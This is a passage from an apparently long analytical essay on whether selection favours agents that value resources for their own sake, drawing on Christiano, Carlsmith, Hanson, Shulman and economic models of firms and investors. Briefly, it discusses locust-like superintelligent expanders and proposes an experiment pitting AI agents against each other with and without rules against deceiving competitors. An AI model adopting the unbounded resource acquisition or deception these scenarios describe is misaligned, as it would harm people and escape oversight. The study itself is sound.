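Finally, people with good values might control everything and still fail. They might build a powerful AI that does not share their values, or one that does, and then find they no longer endorse those values. They might get into a war with aliens. One could reply that fanatics are just as likely to bungle their plans, but Crawford thinks the comparison is uneven because a future can go badly in many ways and well in only a few. A better reply is that Christiano's claim is comparative. He thinks a world's value depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it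 good, so a group that makes the effort can fail often and still do better than one that never tries.

### Whether long-term values converge

Crawford's split between aligned people and fanatics leaves out a large group in between, patient and well-meaning people who disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely humanity is to reach a nearly ideal future, is mostly about them. It accepts part of Christiano's mechanism. People who care about others in the distant future have more reason to save, and may have more children, so wealth and population could shift towards altruists without anyone being persuaded or forced.

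Forethought gives several reasons not to rely on this argument. Patient people may want something selfish, such as a very long and pleasant life for themselves, or may serve a misguided cause. The most important decisions might come before patient groups have gained much influence. In Crawford's two-group model, a group that starts at 1% with a 10% advantage still has less than 3% after ten steps. Discounting the future could also turn out to be morally right, in which case selection for patience would favour a mistaken view.

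Christiano expects people's values to be fairly similar after reflection. Forethought thinks today's agreement is weak evidence for that, because much of it concerns goods that are useful for almost any aim. A hedonist and someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want can both vote for a hospital. But if they had the technology to create any life they liked, the hedonist might choose uniform bliss with almost no desires, in which the other would see little value. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so small differences in their values could become much larger as they do more.

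Social pressure also makes people's values look more alike than they otherwise might. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after intense federal pressure. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If groups in the distant future no longer depended on one another for trade or safety, they would have less reason to conform.

If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, better reasoning might lead everyone to them, but the truths could be so strange that people would not want to act on them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people who start with different values would come to agree. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, they would need to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them with the fewest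 resources.

Christiano also observes that people's concern tends to widen as their basic needs are met. Economic reasoning supports this. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, whereas a tenth life saved matters as much as the first, so people who become extremely rich can be expected to give away a growing share of their money. Forethought finds some merit in this argument but notes that today's billionaires still give away little. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish desires also have no limit. A person might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have more monuments than a rival.

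### Trade between people who disagree

People whose values never converge could still trade. This is why Christiano made his estimate conditional on successful bargaining, and Forethought considers such trade the most promising route to a very good future. If most people wanted a comfortable version of ordinary human life and a small minority wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People could also cooperate on the same project. For example, those who value bliss and those who value wisdom could create beings who are both happy and wise.

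People who differ in patience can also gain by trading. Suppose two people would each value a benefit at £1,000 if it came today, but it is due in 200 years. The one who discounts at 3% a year values it at about £3 now, and the one who discounts at 1% values it at about £137. At any price in between, both gain if the impatient person sells it to the patient one. Through such trades, patient people could gain control of the distant future much faster than by saving alone, which would partly address the worry that selection has too little time.

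Patient groups would then have to trade with one another, which is harder. Forethought expects small gains from trade between groups that do not discount the future and value each additional unit of resources as much as the first. Each group has its own best use for every star, so it gives up something with every star it shares. Similar values can make trade even harder. Two people who both care most about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Selection for patience therefore removes the trading partners who would have given up future resources for little in return, and leaves groups that all want as much of those resources as they can get.

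How much this matters depends on how many of those groups have good aims. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the general population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist of the right kind, about one in a hundred of the people competing for the distant galaxies would be. That tenfold advantage is much too small to support Christiano's conclusion if altruists are rare to begin with.

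Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources, which leaves him worse off whether or not he complies. Forethought thinks that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, which would put them at a disadvantage even if nobody ever carried one out. On views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness, a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Trade would also help less if a majority could ban things that only a minority cared about, or if a few people held all the power, because there might then be nobody to bargain for the best values.

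William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, had earlier estimated that if humanity survives, the future would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. This is an average over everything that might happen to a surviving humanity, including lock-in and threats. Christiano's one-tenth is close to it, but describes only what today's mixture of long-term values would produce if people bargained successfully. Crawford's fanatics could change that mixture before any bargaining begins.

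## Whether selection favours wanting resources for their own sake

Suppose two agents earn the same return on their wealth, but at the end of each year one spends 0.1% of what it owns on something it values and the other spends nothing. After 1,000 years the first holds 37% as much as the second, and after 10,000 years about 0.005%. Over a long enough period, an agent most people would call a miser loses nearly all of its relative position even by spending this little.

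As with the miser and the hospital founder, this doesn't show that selection favours wanting resources for their own sake, since an agent that wants them only as a means can also spend nothing until a date it has chosen. Some ends can't wait. A man who wants his elderly mother to be comfortable has to spend money while she is alive. But an agent whose end can wait a thousand years falls behind one that wants resources for their own sake only if its end slows its accumulation in the meantime. That could happen if it turns down profitable deals that it thinks wrong, pays for checks on its successors, or misjudges which purchases serve its purpose.

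The form of these costs matters as much as their size. The table gives the wealth of three agents, each starting with £100,000 and earning 5% a year, as a percentage of what they would have had without the cost.

| Years | Loses 0.1% of its wealth every year | Loses a tenth of its wealth once | Pays £1,000 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 80% |

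A yearly loss proportional to wealth compounds until almost nothing is left, whereas a single loss does not compound. A fixed yearly payment has much the same effect as a single loss, because it becomes a smaller share of the agent's wealth as that wealth grows. A payment of £1,000 that is 1% of the agent's wealth in the first year is about 0.01% of it a century later.

### Locusts and other rivals

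Carlsmith's locusts suggest one loss that could compound. He imagines them racing other agents to settle galaxies, burning almost everything in each galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. A settled region whose edge moves 1% faster takes in about 3% more space, so anyone who wanted to use the galaxies, whether for paperclips or for happy people, would think the gain far too small to justify the burning. Agents with those two goals could agree not to burn galaxies, but the locusts would refuse.

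Other settlers can copy the locusts, but they lose much of what they came for. If keeping pace means burning nine-tenths of every galaxy, they end up with half the territory and only a tenth of its original contents, or 5% of the total. The locusts lose nothing they care about. In this race, the strategy-stealing assumption can hold for territory but fail for what the settlers wanted from it.

A miser would hate the race too, because he wants to keep wealth and the locusts destroy it. In this example, selection therefore favours agents that value fast growth, and valuing resources for their own sake gives no advantage. The example also depends on facts about space travel that nobody has established, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on them. People often tell him that ships would soon reach a maximum speed and that settled galaxies would be easier to defend than to attack, and their confidence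 surprises him. One reader of his talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value.

When an audience member pointed out that the first locusts would be only half-locusts, Carlsmith replied that there would still be a gradient. An agent that starts to value a useful thing partly for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that doesn't, and its successors may gain a little more by going further. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism already tends towards valuing power for its own sake, and allowed that such forces may be at work now.

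How strongly selection favours wanting resources for their own sake depends on how the competitors would behave without that desire. If the owners of a family firm become fond of growth and pay themselves less, their firm outgrows its rivals because it spends less. If the owners already took no money out, the firm would not gain this advantage.

Carlsmith lists other disadvantages that good values may carry, and they differ in whether they compound:

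- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. If honesty reduces the yearly return from 5% to 4.9%, an honest agent holds about 39% as much as a dishonest one after 1,000 years.
- The most effective methods may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent minds and its rival doesn't. Refusing to use them also compounds if they would have raised the rate of growth.
- Good agents may have to protect vulnerable people. If the number of people stays the same while wealth grows, this cost resembles the fixed £1,000. It could rise if enemies threatened those people and demanded more as their protector grew richer.
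- Good agents may stop to think. At 5% growth, a ten-year pause costs 39% of an agent's relative wealth once, and nothing after that. In a race to launch space probes, though, the first to arrive may keep what they reach, so even a short delay could be permanent.
- Other agents may not care what their successors value, and so save the expense of guarding against value drift. Each new generation of staff, children or copies needs checking, so this cost probably grows with the agent.
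- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. This would work like a higher propagation rate in Crawford's model.

Most of the disadvantages on Carlsmith's list come from having good values, and have little to do with whether an agent wants resources for their own sake. An agent that wants resources only to make paperclips can also lie, exploit people and skip reflection. Someone could accept the whole list and still think that wanting resources for their own sake gives an agent no advantage over wanting them as a means.

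One questioner also challenged Carlsmith's choice of opponent, asking whether a bad agent might be at a disadvantage too, since it could also have scruples. Carlsmith conceded that his method was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible values for a rival that beats good ones. A bad agent might instead have moral constraints or weak dependants to protect. He thought this was a reason for hope, since real competition might never produce the rival he had in mind. He also doubts that agents can be ranked from most to least competitive. A shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land, and A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A.

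He did not withdraw the point about moral constraints. If winning requires ruthlessness, agents that refuse to be ruthless are at a disadvantage whatever their rivals want. He also thinks the most worrying locusts would be superintelligent, because good agents could not then count on being cleverer than them.

### How a means becomes an end

Carlsmith's gradient requires a reason why valuing a means for its own sake would help. The clearest formal account of such a reason comes from evolutionary economics. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything other than descendants, when only descendants count in evolution. They show that a creature that fully understood its world would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants, but no creature is born with that understanding. Natural selection can produce a taste for carrots far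 more easily than inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body, because animals that like carrots a little more or less do a little better or worse.

In their model, a creature has one chance to do something risky, such as eating a meal near a jealous rival. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability $p$, and if it doesn't, with probability $q$. It sees only imperfect signs of both probabilities and turns them into estimates by the same rule, even if one sign is much more reliable than the other. It values success at 1 and may also get a value $y$ from eating itself. It eats if $y$ plus its estimate of $p-q$ is above zero. The value of $y$ that leads to the most successes satisfies

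$$E\left[\,p-q \mid \text{estimate of } (p-q) = -y\,\right] = 0.$$

The taste for eating should be just strong enough to leave the creature undecided when eating actually makes no difference on average. If the creature already judges borderline cases correctly, the best $y$ is zero and a taste for food adds nothing.

In one of their examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the creature sees it exactly. Refusing the meal always gives a one-in-three chance of success, but the creature's signal about refusing is pure noise. The best taste for eating is $y = 1/3$, which raises the creature's success rate from 50% to 52.5%. A creature that knew the one-in-three figure would succeed 55.6% of the time with no taste for food. Valuing the means for its own sake here makes up for a little under half of the success lost to poor information.

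The best taste can also be negative, since a creature that overrates borderline chances does better if it dislikes taking them. Applied to wealth, the model implies that selection favours a love of acquiring it only among agents that would otherwise pass up borderline opportunities they should take. Their average error doesn't determine whether they would pass these up. A merchant may think a typical voyage raises his chances of success by 40 percentage points when it raises them by only 30, but he could still benefit from loving voyages if he is too pessimistic about the borderline ones.

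Samuelson and Swinkels also describe a related argument by the economist Arthur Robson. A creature that judged foods by how many of its children survived would have too few results to learn from, but one that enjoys nutritious food learns something from every meal. Someone saving to build a hospital in 200 years has a worse problem, because she will never see the result, while a miser can check his balance every day. She can still use her own balance to measure progress without caring about it for its own sake, though she might come to care. Later sections describe laboratory cases in which means become ends.

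Of the formal models in this debate, this one most directly supports the idea that selection can make agents value a means for its own sake. However, it covers a single decision, with no wealth that carries over or compounds, and it doesn't predict a general appetite for resources. Much of the paper explains why tastes should vary with the situation, for example why cashews in a bowl are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry. Several things on Frankena's list of what is good may themselves have started as means to having descendants, so people don't always lose something they value when a means becomes an end.

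A creature can also be driven to get something that it will not enjoy very much. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) start from evidence that people expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get, and argue that evolution may have produced this gap. A person with this tendency could pursue wealth as persistently as a miser while getting little satisfaction from it, and an observer who saw only the pursuit might wrongly conclude that he wanted wealth for its own sake.

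### Firms that keep their earnings

Economists have debated a similar question about firms. Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that those that do will prosper and the others will shrink. Dutta and Radner (1999) built a model to test this argument in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. In their model, firms that maximise profit are certain to go bankrupt, while some others last for ever.

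Each firm has a reserve of capital and earnings that vary randomly around an average. Its owner decides when to withdraw money, and the firm goes bankrupt if the reserve falls to zero. Profit here means the expected total of withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the interest rate. The most profitable policy is to withdraw nothing while the reserve is below a certain ceiling and to withdraw any excess above it, because past the ceiling an extra pound in the firm is worth less to the owner than a pound in hand. The reserve therefore never grows beyond the ceiling, so a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out, and given unlimited time such a run is bound to come.

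An owner who always pays out less than the firm earns on average has a chance of avoiding this. In the simplest case, the probability that the firm survives for ever is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s},$$

where $m$ is average yearly earnings, $w$ is the yearly payout, $y$ is the starting reserve and $s$ is the variance of earnings. Take a firm with a reserve of £10 million and average earnings of £2 million a year, with a standard deviation of £5 million. If it pays out £1 million a year, it has a 55% chance of lasting for ever. If it pays out nothing, the chance is 80%, and if it pays out the full £2 million, it is certain to fail.

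Patience also affects how long the profit maximisers survive. At 5% interest, the most profitable ceiling for this firm's reserve is about £21 million, and the firm survives for 64 years on average. At 1%, the ceiling is about £42 million and the average life is roughly 1,900 years. The firm is certain to fail eventually at either rate, but a more patient owner keeps a larger reserve against losses.

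The model favours owners who want their firms to grow for the sake of growth. A founder who cares only about the firm's survival will pay out nothing and have an 80% chance of the firm lasting for ever. One who gives £1 million a year to a school has a 55% chance. With a thousand founders of each kind, about 800 of the first firms and 550 of the second would last for ever. The survivors' reserves would grow by an average of £2 million and £1 million a year respectively, so the school's supporters would end up with about a quarter of the total. This disadvantage is far milder than the 0.005% in the opening calculation, because a larger reserve doesn't bring higher earnings in this version of the model, so the money given to the school would not have compounded if the firm had kept it.

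Dutta and Radner argue that founders who don't maximise profit can still attract investors, because some firms are productive enough to pay the going return with something to spare. In their example, the founder builds the extra reserve by leaving his own share of the profits in the firm. The argument fails if everyone can copy the most productive business instantly, because investors would then have no reason to back anyone but a profit maximiser. Takeovers might also limit how much a founder can accumulate.

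The founder in that example forgoes money now so that his firm will survive. The model doesn't specify why, and Dutta and Radner say they are agnostic about what such founders want. In their model, selection favours holding money back whether the founder loves the firm for itself or plans to leave it to a university.

In other models, different kinds of firms survive. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) describes their earlier model, in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. Only profit maximisers survive, but the resulting economy is inefficient. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that if firms are large enough to affect one another, a firm may survive better by giving up some profit when this hurts its rivals more. An instrumental acquirer could copy that strategy unless it objected to harming others, which adds another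 case to Carlsmith's list of moral constraints.

### Investors that markets select

Blume and Easley (1992) asked the same question about investors in *Evolution and market behavior*, comparing those who follow fixed rules and save the same proportion of their wealth. The winners divide their money among possible outcomes in proportion to each outcome's true probability. This rule maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth rather than expected wealth.

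A bet on a fair coin pays £2.20 for every £1 staked if it lands heads, and nothing otherwise. A miser who wants the largest expected fortune stakes everything each time, because each £1 staked returns £1.10 on average. After ten tosses, his chance of having any money left is one in 1,024. An investor who stakes a twelfth of her money each time will typically have about 63 times her starting sum after 1,000 tosses. So wanting as much wealth as possible can lead someone to lose it quickly. An altruist who wants the largest expected number of hospital beds would also stake everything and face the same risk.

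Later, Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let investors choose how much to save. In their main result, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs decide who survives. Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), a draft written for a conference, expresses this as a survival index for each investor $i$:

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \ln\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

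Here $\beta_i$ is the discount factor, the weight that the investor gives to next year relative to this year. A discount rate of 3% gives a factor of about 0.97. The true probability of event $s$ is $\rho_s$, and the investor's estimate of it is $\rho^i_s$. The sum measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are, and is zero if they are exactly right. Any investor whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

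Suppose two investors trade each year on an event that has a 50% chance of happening. One estimates that chance correctly and has a discount rate of 3%. The other thinks the chance is 60% and has a discount rate of 1%. Their indices are −0.0296 and −0.0304, so the more patient investor narrowly loses. Her ten-point error lowers her index slightly more than her lower discount rate raises it. If she had thought the chance was 55%, she would have won easily.

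The index doesn't depend on how much satisfaction an investor gets from different amounts of consumption, or on what the investor does with the money. Someone who spends on opera survives as well as someone who spends on medicine if they are equally patient and equally accurate. This is the strongest formal support for the view that competition for wealth doesn't favour any particular ends. It also suggests that reflection needn't be a disadvantage, since correcting mistaken beliefs raises an investor's index, although thinking about what is worth wanting doesn't.

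The model shows that selection favours patience among people who spend at different rates. Its most important limit is that it can't show what happens when someone wants only to hold wealth, because Blume and Easley assume that every investor badly wants to consume at least a little and discounts the future at least slightly. This also excludes the founder who spends nothing until her hospital opens. The model also assumes that total resources stay within a fixed limit, and its conclusions may fail if the economy grows too quickly.

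Investors in the model can also buy protection against every possible event. In real markets they can't, and Blume and Easley show that an investor's attitude to consumption can then affect survival. The economist Coury finds that when some of these protections are missing, some people with lasting mistakes can survive in the market, whatever their discount rates. An investor's desires could matter in such a market, but neither result implies that wanting wealth for its own sake helps.

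### What better planning would change

Christiano argues that once competitors plan well, selection between them should no longer depend on what they ultimately want. This is the main reason to expect agents that want resources for their own sake to lose whatever advantage they have.

The model by Samuelson and Swinkels supports part of this. A taste for the means, such as food, helps only because creatures misjudge borderline cases. If a creature judged those cases perfectly, the taste could only do harm, by leading it to eat when it shouldn't. Similarly, a king who loves territory may conquer a desert that costs more to defend than it yields, which a king who wanted territory only for its taxes would leave alone. A love of resources can therefore become a compounding disadvantage, as scruples or spending can.

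A planner is unlikely to have perfect understanding, though. If its mistakes lost it 0.1% more of its wealth each year than a terminal acquirer's mistakes did, it would have 37% as much wealth as the acquirer after 1,000 years. Over a few decades, such a small difference would be hard to see among ordinary swings in fortune, so a planner might not discover it for centuries. The size of both agents' mistakes can also change as planners improve.

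Christiano's argument also doesn't cover all of Carlsmith's list. Better planning lets an agent see when lying would help it, but doesn't make an honest agent willing to lie. It also doesn't help settlers who must burn galaxies to keep up with locusts, because they can already see that the burning is wasteful. But better planning should make it easier to protect people and to check that successors keep the same values, and Christiano expects AI systems to be able to pass on their goals unchanged.

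An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could start groups of AI agents with equal resources and have them compete over a long period, telling some to acquire as much as possible and others to acquire resources for a stated purpose at the end. They could repeat this with more capable agents, and with and without rules against deceiving competitors. If the agents with a purpose and no rules caught up as capability rose, Christiano would be right that planning puts capable agents at little disadvantage. If those with rules stayed behind at every level of capability, their disadvantage would come from refusing to deceive.

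## Whether competition ends and the resources get spent

### The missing last date

The hospital founder in the opening section never opens her hospital, because her money always does more good if she waits another year. Suppose her discount rate is zero, and her money would pay for one hospital today and grows 5% a year faster than the cost of building.

| When she spends the money | Hospitals |
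|---|---|
| Now | 1 |
| After 100 years | 132 |
| After 200 years | 17,300 |
| After 300 years | 2.27 million |
| Never | 0 |

No date is best, because waiting another year always brings 5% more hospitals. If she compares "now" with "next year" every January and takes the better option, she makes no mistake in any single year but ends up with the worst result in the table.

Suppose her wealth grows by $g$ a year, she discounts later benefits at a rate $\rho$, and each year she runs a risk $h$ of losing everything. Waiting another year is better as long as

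$$(1+g)(1-h) > 1+\rho.$$

Discounting or the risk of loss will make her spend only if it is high enough. If her money grows 5% a year with no risk, she has to discount at more than 5% a year before she spends anything. If she doesn't discount, the risk of losing everything has to exceed 4.8% a year. At a 1% annual risk, she keeps waiting if she cares only about the average number of hospitals, although her chance of having any money left after 1,000 years is about one in 23,000.

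Falling growth is a more dependable reason for her to stop waiting. Suppose growth starts at 5% and halves every century. With a discount rate of 1%, she spends after about 230 years, when her money has grown 320-fold. With a rate of 0.1%, she spends after about 560 years. If she doesn't discount at all, she always gains by waiting longer, but the gain becomes tiny. After 1,000 years, the remaining growth totals only 0.7%, so almost any risk would be enough to make her build.

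Patient agents would also spend more if their satisfaction had a ceiling, like the bliss of Ramsey's families. For the savers in the first section, every doubling of the budget adds the same satisfaction, so one with a discount rate of zero would spend nothing. If each doubling instead halved the distance to a ceiling on satisfaction, a completely patient saver would spend about 2.5% of her wealth a year.

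The founder could also choose a date to start spending and stick to it. Any date would be slightly worse than the next one, but far better than never. Rivals make this harder, because someone who stops accumulating may lose what she has to someone who doesn't. Writers have worked out this problem most fully for the settlement of space. The number of stars that anyone can reach is finite, so growth has to end, but a race to get there first might destroy much of what the settlers wanted.

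### Hanson's race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send out "seeds", small craft that land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from light-years away. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists start with varied aims and act independently, and that the process runs long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

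The number of successful offspring that a colony at the very front can expect is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A},$$

where $R$ is what the colony has gathered by the time it launches, $C$ is the cost of one seed, and $A$ is how many seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the front, $G$ settles at exactly one. If it were two, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front, and this would continue until nobody had anything to spare. A colony that launches a million seeds therefore expects to lose all but one of them.

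Colonists at the front would also spend a great deal of their resources on sturdier craft. If the danger per light-year is constant and only one plain craft in a trillion survives the trip, halving that danger would let one in a million survive. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each sturdier craft as on a plain one.

This process favours complete patience, but only about investments whose returns keep up with the moving front. Hanson's colonists discount anything that falls behind it. They also don't put off spending forever, even though they face no last date for it. A colony grows until its growth rate falls to its discount rate, then immediately puts nearly everything into seeds for new colonies. The resources therefore get spent, but only on further expansion.

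The problem returns in one version of the model, where seeds face the same danger on every light-year and care only about their average number of descendants. Each seed then does better to fly past the crowded stars and land farther on, so none ever lands. Hanson calls this result nonsensical and concludes that colonists in that situation can't be indifferent to risk.

He calls the whole process a wildfire in the "cosmic commons". The fire burns the kindling, meaning resources that support fast growth, and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of settling down to use what is left, because they have inherited the aims of ancestors who raced. The region behind the front is then nearly empty, with large amounts of untouched resources that support only slow growth.

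Hanson revised this picture in 2008 in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He still expects hard lives with few luxuries at the front, and desperate measures among those just behind it. Stragglers accept worse stars, send more and slower seeds, and try anything, however unlikely to work, that might return them to the lead. But he thinks a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves behind a few colonists who give up the race. Selection works against this only weakly, because it barely makes the lineage less competitive. The few who stay can multiply and fill the empty stars around them, so a region that would have been dead becomes, in his words, "lively and full".

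How these settlers use their stars depends on their aims, which Hanson thinks could be somewhat arbitrary. A lineage that races as hard as any other could leave behind people who love music. A lineage that leaves nobody behind contributes nothing to the settled region, however fast it travels. The race still limits who can settle, because a lineage too slow to reach a region cannot settle it.

Hanson's 2008 revision depends on the assumption that even a moderately developed colony can repel invaders with far fewer resources than the invasion would take, which would let the first settlers stay indefinitely. The 1998 model left out differences in the resources needed to defend a star. Hanson allows that weapons fired from a distance might still destroy a colony without capturing it. He is forecasting a million years ahead, and he claims only that his whole set of assumptions has at least a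 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants.

### Racing with a purpose

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, gave a more optimistic answer in 2012 on his blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, like Carlsmith's, want only to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could travel at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating lives worth living.

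Shulman's main argument is that instructions to create happy lives at the end would add very little weight to a probe. A probe that can copy itself and build new launch sites already needs an AI to run it, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge. The instructions might add one part in a billion to that data, which is itself a small part of the probe next to its engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman guessed that they might slow the probe by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than either side would lose to uneven distances between stars or collisions with debris.

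The expansion of the universe gives selection limited time to work on small differences in speed. Distant galaxies recede faster than nearer ones, so only those within a few billion light-years are within reach. In an endless universe that wasn't expanding, even a difference of one part in a trillion would matter. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken nearly everything beyond. Falling growth limits selection in the same way in the founder's case.

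Shulman also argued that burning resources for speed becomes pointless as the frontier fills. He expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources early on, whenever this increased the total they could later use. Suppose settlers have a fixed period before the remaining galaxies recede out of reach. Travelling 1% faster throughout that period adds about 3% to the volume they settle, but doing so only in the last tenth adds just 0.3%, and at the very end it adds nothing. The Eudaimonians can therefore use all the resources of the last galaxies they reach.

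One commenter on the post agreed, provided people controlled a large share of the frontier from the start and had the foresight and self-control to race first and use their stars later. The reply was that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it.

A more sceptical commenter raised three objections:

- *The goals might mutate.* A probe whose copy had lost the instructions about happiness might spread faster and take over from inside the Eudaimonians' own front. Shulman had already answered this in the post. Computers can keep several copies of their instructions, compare them and correct errors, so harmful changes should be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.
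- *Defence might use up everything.* If captured stars were hard to hold, their owners would have to spend all they had on weapons merely to survive. Shulman replied that the distances between stars are very large. He conceded that threats could interfere with plans to wait trillions of years until the universe is colder and computing is cheaper, but said that an owner could instead use the resources quickly.
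- *Nobody might build such probes.* A probe that makes strangers happy in another galaxy earns its builder nothing, and one that only reproduces is simpler. Shulman answered that the first launches would need a huge collective effort, and that a Locust probe is hardly an exciting cause. People would more readily support probes that offered them some defence, sent back resources or knowledge, or created things they valued.

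The commenter doubted that selfish sponsors would care about suffering in the worlds they supported. Shulman expected at least some people to use the few resources needed to offset it with happiness elsewhere, and the commenter became somewhat less pessimistic.

Shulman's answer on defence affects the problem that patient owners have no deadline for using their resources. An owner with secure holdings can always wait for a better time to use them, but one who fears attack has a reason to use them now. Some insecurity might therefore lead owners to use resources that a perfectly safe and patient owner would leave unused forever. Too much insecurity would lead them to spend those resources on weapons.

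The trillionth is an informed guess about the weight of a set of instructions, and it doesn't cover the other disadvantages on Carlsmith's list. Stopping to think before launch causes a far longer delay than carrying a few extra gigabytes. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range. With no rivals, even a million-year pause would lose only about 0.02% of them, so nearly all the danger in pausing comes from competition.

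### How much a race would burn

Hanson doesn't estimate what share of all resources the colonists would destroy, and his model is consistent with a very small share. If they used only the starlight emitted during the race, nearly all the energy in the stars would remain. This point came up in a 2026 online discussion in which Wei Dai argued that a race would be very wasteful.

Others in the discussion thought a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources would be enough to send out a vast number of probes at close to the speed of light, and that spending more would hardly help. Basic physics supports them on speed. A probe at 99% of the speed of light crosses 1,000 light-years in about 1,010 years. At 99.9%, the trip takes 1,001 years and needs three and a half times as much energy. Going to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and shortens the trip by less than a year.

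Wei Dai replied that competitors could send more ships instead of faster ones, including warships and escorts. He illustrated this with a simple game in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals that player's share of the total spending on the race. If player A spends $c_A$ and player B spends $c_B$, A ends up with

$$\left(0.5 - c_A\right) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}.$$

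Each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, half of what they own. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had spent anything, so each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1. If ten players each start with a tenth of a galaxy, by the same calculation each spends 90% of it, and together they waste 45% of the two galaxies.

How much the players spend depends heavily on how much each gains by outspending the other. In Wei Dai's version, a player who spends twice as much as the rival gets two-thirds of the prize. If spending twice as much won only about 52%, each player would spend 5% of what they owned. People who think probes quickly reach a maximum useful speed and number believe the real race is closer to the second case.

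One participant who had spent time on the question originally thought Hanson was probably right that a race would squander most of the galaxy, but later lowered his estimate to about 30%. He also doubted that selection would have time to produce locust-like colonists within a single galaxy, because probes could probably reach every star in one or two hops. Hanson's argument needs many generations of colonists, so it applies better to travel between galaxies. The participant added that nobody yet has a strong argument either way.

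### Attack and defence

Even if the race to reach empty stars uses few resources, agents might keep competing over occupied ones, depending on how much an attacker must use to overcome each unit of defence.

Suppose two civilisations own equally rich galaxies, and one of them, a "locust", would put everything it has into conquest. If an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the defender, the other can keep itself safe with a tenth of its galaxy and use the rest for whatever it values. If both sides have to spend the same amount, it must put everything into defence. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, even that won't keep it safe. Five such locusts acting together would force it to spend half its galaxy on defence, even with the ten-to-one advantage.

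Torres (2018), a philosopher who argues against settling space, expects something close to the worst case. According to Ćirković's reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Torres predicts that people who spread through space will split into many species with different cultures, politics and religions. Without a common authority, Torres expects, they will live in constant fear of one another, as Thomas Hobbes thought people would without a state. Torres also thinks future weapons might destroy whole galaxies.

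Ćirković answers that attackers would face enormous delays and supply problems, while defenders could see them coming and concentrate their forces. Defenders who were losing could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Even if settlers had occupied 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended, so a civilisation seeking resources would do better to go to those. He also calculates that a weapon that destroyed the galaxy by pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would have to convert the mass of more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and would take at least ten million years to do it.

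His point about undefended stars weakens as the frontier fills, and it hardly applies to attackers who want something other than resources. He expects wars of religion or ideology to be rare because it is easier to spread ideas by radio. He also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, which our distant descendants will have left behind. But elsewhere in the paper he argues that an agent that wanted to build spaceships would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. That is selection for a locust-like aim, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that selection will have stopped mattering.

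In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart, in which each side controls its whole galaxy and has the best technology that physics allows. He concludes that the attacker would have to spend far more than the defender, that the war would last millions of years or longer, and that it would leave both sides permanently poorer.

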